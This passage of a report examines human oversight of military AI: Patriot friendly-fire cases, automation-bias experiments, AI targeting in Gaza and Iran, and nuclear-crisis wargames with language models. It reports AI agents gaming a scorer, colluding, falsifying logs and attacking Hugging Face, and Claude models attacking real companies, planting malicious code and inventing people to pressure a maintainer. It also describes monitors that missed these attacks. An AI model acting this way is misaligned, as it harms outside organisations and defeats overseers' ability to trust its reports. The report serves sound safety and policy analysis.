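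Eleven days later, another battery in automatic mode accidentally killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. FlightGlobal also reported that an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the battery targeted the plane.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, blamed a mismatch between Patriot and the war in Iraq. Designers had made Patriot largely automatic so that it could handle heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it encountered nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If a system caught every missile and mistook a friendly plane for one on only 1 flight in 10,000, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones over that war. A crew that approved every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time. A crew trained mostly on missile attacks would not expect so many false alarms.

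The crews may also have lost some of the skills they needed. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking everything else in the air had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board called for more control by operators, supported by new software, displays and training. It was puzzled that the encrypted identification system had never been properly fixed, even though exercises had already shown that it performed poorly. The British investigators' commander wanted every aircraft to test its identification signal with a ground or air controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. In 2004, the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the British recommendations.

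### Experiments on automation bias

Accident inquiries start from cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often people accept bad advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to measure how much people rely on advice with an experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

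Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then got advice and could change their answer. The advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Each person did five practice rounds and ten real ones.

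In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, those least familiar with AI changed their answer 19 per cent of the time, those moderately familiar 29 per cent and those most familiar 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more learn its limits. People who got every practice round right followed the algorithm 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested made people less than two percentage points more likely to follow it.

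But changing an answer is not always a mistake. During practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. A better sign of bias is whether people took the right advice. Among participants with little confidence in their own skill, Horowitz and Kahn compared changes that corrected an error with changes that introduced one. Corrections made up about half of these changes among those who knew least about AI and nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most. This suggests that training could help, though people who know about AI may also differ in other ways.

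The experiment probably made independent judgment easier than it is in the field. Participants answered before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's label first. Participants also didn't risk death if they hesitated.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, gives reasons to expect more automation bias among officers than among the public. Officers are under pressure to decide quickly, and the average officer may not know enough about AI to understand its risks. These are hypotheses, and the paper says neither automation bias nor its opposite, algorithm aversion, has been tested enough with military decision-support software.

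The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The task was civilian, but the lesson applies readily to military systems. If an officer can approve a target with one click but must write a justification to reject it, the design favours approval before anyone has looked at the evidence. The Report adds that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

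### From recommendation to strike

In principle, AI-assisted targeting gives people more time than air defence does. Israel's Gospel system, which its forces have used in Gaza since 2023, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. A human analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on, and the targeting division can then send it to the air force, the navy or ground troops. A second system, Lavender, marks people as suspected militants. Both systems draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025).

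The most detailed claims about how people reviewed these recommendations come from the press. In 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 people. Their sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that an internal check of a sample had found about 10 per cent of the names to be wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, but this is not an estimate of how many were wrongly attacked. The Israeli military denies this account and says it assesses every strike to minimise harm to civilians, and no public inquiry has settled the dispute.

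Even if the figures are right, they measure only one kind of error. The same sources said that commanders routinely allowed 5 to 20 civilian deaths for each suspected militant. The New York Times reported that Israel used AI analysis of phone calls to help locate the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. The strikes that followed killed him and more than 125 civilians. The software may have done what its users wanted. People chose the bombs and accepted the risk to everyone nearby, and a more accurate program wouldn't have changed that decision.

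In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States attacked 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Central Command says people made the final decisions. The first day's average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't by itself show that reviews were rushed, because many people can work at once. Twenty officers who each worked 12 hours would have had about 14 minutes for each of the first 1,000 targets, and 200 officers would have had more than two hours. Officers may also have reviewed many fixed sites before the war. An outsider can't tell whether their approval was a meaningful check without knowing how many reviewers there were and what they checked.

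The worst known error of that war was an airstrike on a school in Minab that killed about 170 civilians, most of them children. The authorities have been investigating whether AI played any part, but no link has been established. An outdated map, a mistyped coordinate or bad intelligence from a human source could produce the same result. Press reports have described a 20-year-old student who died in an American strike in Iraq in 2024 as the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted strike. This establishes that AI was used in the targeting process, but not that it caused the death.

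CNN, citing unnamed sources, described a near miss in the spring of 2026 after American special operations staff used AI to write part of an intelligence report. The report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to stop the ship when further checks found the mistake. Supervision worked, but only just, and the mistake could have brought American forces into a confrontation with China. A well-written report may be harder to doubt than a symbol on a radar screen, because its reader has to go back to the original intelligence to find out which sentences it supports.

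Very little is documented about error rates in AI-assisted targeting. The one widely quoted figure comes from anonymous sources and measures whether the software put the right names on a list, not how often reviewers caught the wrong ones.

### When automation reduces mistakes

Giving people more control would not have prevented every accident. The crew of the Vincennes had the altitude wrong even though the ship's computer had it right. The main task of the Patriot batteries was to stop missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable success against the nine missiles that threatened defended areas. None of the nine did any damage. A crew that stopped to question each alarm might have saved three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through to a camp full of soldiers.

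People can also trust machines too little. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the people who knew least about AI were among the least willing to follow an algorithm, although its advice was as accurate for them as for anyone else. An officer with the same attitude might ignore a correct warning that a target is a hospital.

Mishra and colleagues expect AI to reduce misidentification and harm to civilians. They describe systems that pause an attack when they detect people passing through the target area or symbols that mark humanitarian sites, but they offer no data on how well this works. Automation bias does less harm with these systems than with software that proposes targets, unless waiting lets an enemy weapon through. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a warning to pause usually loses some time and perhaps a target, whereas wrongly accepting a proposal to attack may kill the wrong people.

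### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors need time to make a decision, but the amount matters less than whether they can get new evidence and learn from it before deciding. Rogers had almost four times as long as the Patriot crew and spent much of it hearing the same mistaken belief from different people. A few more seconds could have helped the Patriot crew a great deal, because the Tornado's flight path was about to show that the computer was wrong.

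That evidence has to be independent of whatever produced the first judgment. The crew's query to the Tornado didn't provide such evidence, and neither did the approval Rogers got from his superior. The captain of the Sides had a separate radar and a sounder opinion, but he deferred to a system he thought was better. Armed forces could make such disagreement routine by asking a second unit for its assessment before telling it the first unit's. For targeting software, a reviewer would need some evidence not selected by the program, such as a fresh image or the opinion of an analyst who knows the district.

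Supervisors also need real freedom to refuse. The Patriot crew were allowed to hold fire, but their training encouraged them to fire, and a crew that held fire against a real anti-radiation missile might have died. An officer reviewing targets in an office faces less danger but may have a quota, an impatient commander or a form to fill in for every rejection. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov was confident enough to doubt a computer partly because he could call the alarm false without anyone's permission.

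Armed forces could test whether their reviewers meet these conditions. Airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. A targeting unit could similarly add known false targets to the recommendations, with safeguards so that nobody could attack them, and count how many the reviewers reject.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. One group of reviewers rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, so about 2 per cent of the recommendations it approves are wrong. A second group rejects only ten wrong ones and nine right ones, so about 9 per cent of those it approves are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review. Both groups could truthfully report that a person had made every final decision. No government has published such figures for Maven, the Gospel or Lavender.

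## Do advanced AI models stay within the limits they are given?

Reviewers have less to catch if a model keeps to its limits by itself. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and the inquiries that followed provide the most detailed public evidence on how advanced models respond to such limits. Researchers have also put language models in charge of nuclear-armed states in simulated crises, which gives some idea of the advice these models might offer, though none of this evidence comes from an armed force.

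### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in practice software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

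The trouble started with exercises that, by mistake, had no solution. Agents stuck on these looked for another way to pass the automatic scorer, and soon found out how to produce the required data without solving the exercise. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they tried to find a way to deceive it. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

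The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in. According to METR, they did so because they expected the results to help everyone cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent declined. The others were surprisingly well organised. One coordinator handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. A commander using hundreds of agents therefore couldn't assume that misconduct would be confined to one of them.

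About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records METR examined contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that METR noticed were all small tests, and in their reasoning the agents mentioned only fooling the scorer, but a false log would also mislead a human investigator. METR couldn't rule out subtler falsification, partly because it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI also limited the inquiry's scope, excluding a later intrusion into its own systems and the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

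The agents' motive is consistent with experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which training made a model more likely to act on what it expected a grader to reward. It also complicates the use of audits as a remedy, because these agents expected an audit and responded by working on ways to deceive the auditor.

### Claude on the real internet

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI first disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic described three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth and published a longer assessment. The four cases cover seven runs by four Claude models, each working alone for 10 to 34 hours. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. They weren't told which systems the exercise covered. The filters that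 normally block cyberattacks were off, as is usual in such tests.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with a similar name. It correctly identified the company as real in its reasoning, but treated the similar name and reachable systems as signs that those systems were part of the exercise. It attacked the company in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

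An internal research model began more carefully. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet, and broke into outside accounts. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most replays it kept going, so the fact that it stopped may have been luck. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied that case less closely than the others, but it suggests that giving an agent a way to stop and report that it can't continue would be an easy precaution.

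Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It placed malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding hours of work, and these copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. In replays, clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

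Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September it thought it had given those statements too much weight. It found no goals in the models beyond their assigned tasks, and no attempts at concealment like those of the OpenAI agents.

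Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found six of the seven runs with incidents, or about one in every 23,500 records. The rate could be far higher among agents that did get online, because the others had no chance to attack anyone.

### The British test and its replays

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provide a better basis for estimating how often agents exceed their limits, because AISI deliberately gave all its agents internet access. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI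 cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent.

In the most serious case, which Christiano later cited, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people, because it hadn't thought such instructions necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

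The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and no filters. That set-up did make them possible, but all seven models in the test had the same access, and in 112 of the 122 runs no agent misused it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident with simulated tools to find out what Mythos 5 would have done with better information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). An agent on a long task works from a running summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly in the same circumstances, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was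 out of bounds.

They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the order might also have had more effect if it had appeared in the user's instructions instead of a summary.

Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. An army trying to certify a model could therefore question it about the laws of war, get excellent answers, and still learn little about what it would do 20 hours into a difficult operation.

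Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent has a permitted target but could make progress by attacking someone else.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
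| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but this is only limited reassurance because in its reasoning it mostly cited the difficulty of attacking, not the rules. The more capable OpenAI models that followed it attacked in 7 and then 32 per cent of runs. Anthropic's models attacked less often after Mythos 5, but they also recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often if it believed the target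 was real, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident with an exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The latter two models did so 1 per cent of the time or less in AISI's scenarios. None of these figures can serve as a failure rate for a military agent, though Mythos 5 did much worse than its successors in both tests.

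### What carries over to military agents

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. But a military cyber unit would instruct its agents to carry out cyberattacks, and filters that blocked those attacks would make the agents useless. In this respect, the tests resemble military use more than civilian use.

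The simplest protection is to cut a model off from the internet. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test networks had been isolated as planned. Isolation would also work for a military model that drafts plans or sorts intelligence, but an agent meant to break into an enemy's network needs an outside connection. Its operators could still restrict the addresses it can reach, as AISI now plans to do in its tests. The operators would have to keep the restriction outside the model's control and revise it constantly if the enemy's systems moved or shared equipment with civilian ones.

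Military orders would probably be clearer than the test prompts, which often didn't say what was off limits. That should help with a model like Opus 4.7, which was sensitive to whether someone had authorised an attack, but it would help less with Mythos 5. A model that mistakes real targets for simulated ones is a particular problem for armed forces, because they train constantly on networks and maps built to look real. Such a model would be dangerous even if it followed every rule for exercises.

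Supervisors might not spot the mistake by reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it acts, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An army would do better to check an agent's actions with equipment the agent can't alter than to rely on the agent's explanation.

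The incidents are also relevant to Hegseth's 30-day target for giving troops new models. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misconduct this serious, and the company did not discover its January incident until August.

These inquiries examined American models and were possible because the developers kept records and let outsiders read some. The Chinese and Russian governments could be using agents that behave better or worse. If one of those agents attacked the wrong network, the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or deliberate.

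### Language models in nuclear crises

In the cyber incidents, agents took action, but a military model is more likely to influence a nuclear crisis by giving advice. Researchers have studied such advice mostly through games. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario.

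To see what happened over many rounds, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told this was an accident.

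The models sometimes reduced the violence under pressure, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Strategic nuclear attacks, the most extreme kind, were rare but did occur. Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear options. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models also deceived their opponents by announcing restraint while preparing to attack.

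Deadlines changed the results. In games without a deadline, Claude won every match against a rival model and GPT-5.2 lost every match. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent of its matches and Claude won only a third. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in the open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. An army that tested this model only without deadlines would have thought it was cautious.

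The games may exaggerate the danger. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. A player trying to win a game has less reason to compromise than a leader trying to survive a crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev, for example, both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis. Payne's games also had no human players, so it is unclear whether officers given the same rules would have conceded more.

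*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked simpler questions many more times. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model advised, and sometimes added sentences to the escalation scenarios about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Eight models, four of them Chinese, answered each version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

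The models recommended a nuclear option in 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (the Chinese model GLM) of escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did. Jensen and colleagues see this as consistent with the nuclear taboo, whereas Payne found that the taboo didn't restrain his models. The two results are compatible because Payne's models faced an opponent that hit back round after round, while the benchmark posed a single question with no consequences, so it didn't test what a model would do after a threat failed.

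A threat can be dangerous even if the adviser never recommends carrying it out, because the other side has to decide whether to believe it. But the benchmark can't show that the threats were bad advice. It has no correct answers or human answers to compare them with, and some states do rely on nuclear threats to deter a conventional attack.

The country a model was advising made a large difference. In otherwise identical scenarios, the share of nuclear options averaged 31 per cent across the models for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may reflect real policy, since the models sometimes cited commitments such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But if American planners used a model to play an adversary in an exercise, they would face nuclear threats more often than the same model would recommend them to Washington, and might conclude that they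 had to strike early.

### Advice that changes from one run to the next

The models often gave different advice when given the same prompt again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, though at least four agreed on 67 per cent. More worryingly, on 24 per cent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five runs agreed | Prompts on which only some runs chose a nuclear option |
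|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat on one run in five. A commander who asks once will probably get different advice and never learn that the model sometimes recommends a threat. Two staffs that separately ask the same question will get conflicting advice about whether to make a threat 32 per cent of the time. An officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of being advised to make a threat at least once, so someone who already favours one can easily find support by asking again. If the staff keep only the answer they used, it will look like firm advice to a later investigator.

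Human advisers also disagree, perhaps just as much about these scenarios. But a commander who hears five officers argue knows that the question is hard and can ask each for reasons. A single answer from a model gives no such warning. A staff could run the question 50 times and report how the answers divided, much as Jensen and colleagues advise researchers to do. If 40 of the 50 answers advised against a threat, that would show how consistently the model gives that advice. The advice could still be unsound, because all 50 runs share the same training and may share the same mistake.

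An army could also make a model's answers more consistent by reducing the role of chance in them and using a fixed format. The researchers used a setting that lets chance play a substantial part in each answer, and they shuffled the order of the options between runs. More consistent answers would help an investigator reconstruct the advice the staff had received, but the judgment behind that advice wouldn't be more robust, since other researchers have found that rewording a crisis scenario can also change a model's decision. Gemini, the most consistent model in the benchmark, was also the one that most often recommended using nuclear weapons, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

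Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a good adviser would propose, such as consulting an ally or waiting for better intelligence. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of escalation prompts, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives resembled a listed option with conditions attached, so the format probably didn't cause the main pattern.

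The language of the prompts, which were all in English, may matter more. According to Jensen and colleagues, another researcher found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. The English results may therefore be a poor guide to what a Chinese staff would get from DeepSeek in Chinese. The benchmark included no Russian model.

Little is public about how armed forces configure the models they use. A system that advises a headquarters would have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make it more or less likely to suggest nuclear options. Its instructions might forbid any mention of them, or a planning staff might remove such a restriction to see every option. The documents might repeatedly warn that the country's survival was at stake. In the benchmark, such warnings, together with a mention of a strategic nuclear strike, raised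 DeepSeek's share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points and had no significant effect on five of the other models.

A military staff also cannot assume that newer models will be safer. In AISI's scenarios, which used newer models than either nuclear study, OpenAI's successive models broke limits more often, while Anthropic's later ones did so less. A headquarters that replaced its model would have to repeat its tests on the complete system, in its own language and with its own documents, to learn whether the advice had become more or less safe.

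## Is competition loosening control in the United States, China and Russia?

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced most of the AI models on its classified networks in just over six months, after a quarrel over contract terms. The official in charge praised the new models' speed and their popularity with troops, but gave no error rates. Even so, the public can learn far more about American practice, through court orders, leaked memos and acts of Congress, than about Chinese or Russian practice. The best evidence on China comes from military writing and purchase notices, and the best evidence on Russia comes from wrecked drones, examined and described mostly by Ukrainians.

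### American testing rules under pressure

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which treats moving too slowly as more dangerous than imperfect alignment, also changed the official attitude to testing. In his speech at SpaceX, he listed test and evaluation alongside contracting and data sharing as barriers that the department would now treat as "operational risks". *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account by Lopez, quotes him as saying, "We are blowing up these barriers."

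Slow testing does carry a risk, as the late software at Dhahran showed, and a barrier to testing may simply be a long queue for a test range. But in May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the office that independently checks how major weapons perform in realistic conditions to cut its staff from 94 to 46. A smaller office could still do good work if it had fewer systems to check, but Hegseth was asking for more systems and wanted them sooner.

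The White House memorandum of June 2026 gives officials two instructions that can conflict. It orders an update of Directive 3000.09 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders at every level personally accountable, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). In his letter, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, warned the Pentagon against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on autonomous weapons, has any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

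Congress still has some ways to learn of changes to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain it, and must report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The defence act for 2026 also requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses and a committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced ones, the Institute for Law & AI notes. A draft of the next act would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS. These duties don't stop a weapon from being deployed, but they make it harder to loosen the rules in secret.

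No public evidence shows that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports of one, but also no official statement that none exists. It mentions a project for autonomous armed jet skis that could eventually become such weapons. The Congressional Research Service knew of no frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. So far, the documented loosening in the United States concerns procedures and institutions more than weapons in use.

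### Commercial models on military networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave staff a government version of Google's Gemini, and later added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Pentagon also runs commercial models on classified networks, including within Maven.

AI adoption is uneven, according to anonymous officials interviewed by Vincent (2026) for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. One official refuses to see any product that staff haven't run through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil couldn't build agents or connect to an inbox. Yet in July 2026 the GenAI.mil task force was in Hawaii teaching sailors to build agents.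 If some staff still lack agents, unfinished engineering seems to be the reason, since the second official described a plan to provide such tools.

The rule that every product must pass through AI reverses the usual safeguard, in which a person checks the machine. The rule may catch errors, and it forces people to learn the tool. But an analyst who distrusts the model on a particular subject must still consult it, and the official's office will gradually lose any work done without AI that it could use for comparison.

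### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for military use were already permissive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

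Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he objected to using frontier models to run them because the models were "simply not reliable enough". The Pentagon was concerned about who decides how the military uses AI. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic had asked how the department was using Claude, and officials began to fear that the company would try to block operations it disliked. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

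Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. He threatened two penalties that were hard to reconcile. One was to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and cut it off from military business. The other was to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the risk designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

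Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures for the time being, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
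| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |

The district judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon first argued that the company might access its models through a back door after delivery, but later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also noted that the department kept negotiating a contract after the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

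The appeals court gave more weight to what Anthropic might do next. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company would alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two findings are largely compatible, because a supplier with no access to a delivered model still trains the next version and could train it to refuse.

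On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials of both parties supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before following any process, and that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The designation still stands. By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models, and it expected to finish that month.

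The cases concern the government's powers over its suppliers, so neither ruling settles whether a frontier model is fit to choose targets. Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude existed only in its contract with the Pentagon. The company couldn't see how the department used the model, and the monitor built into the military version could score requests for risk but not block them. Dropping Claude therefore didn't remove a technical safeguard, but the Pentagon lost an outside party that knew how the model failed and had legal grounds to object. Beyond the laws of war, the main remaining limit on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change.

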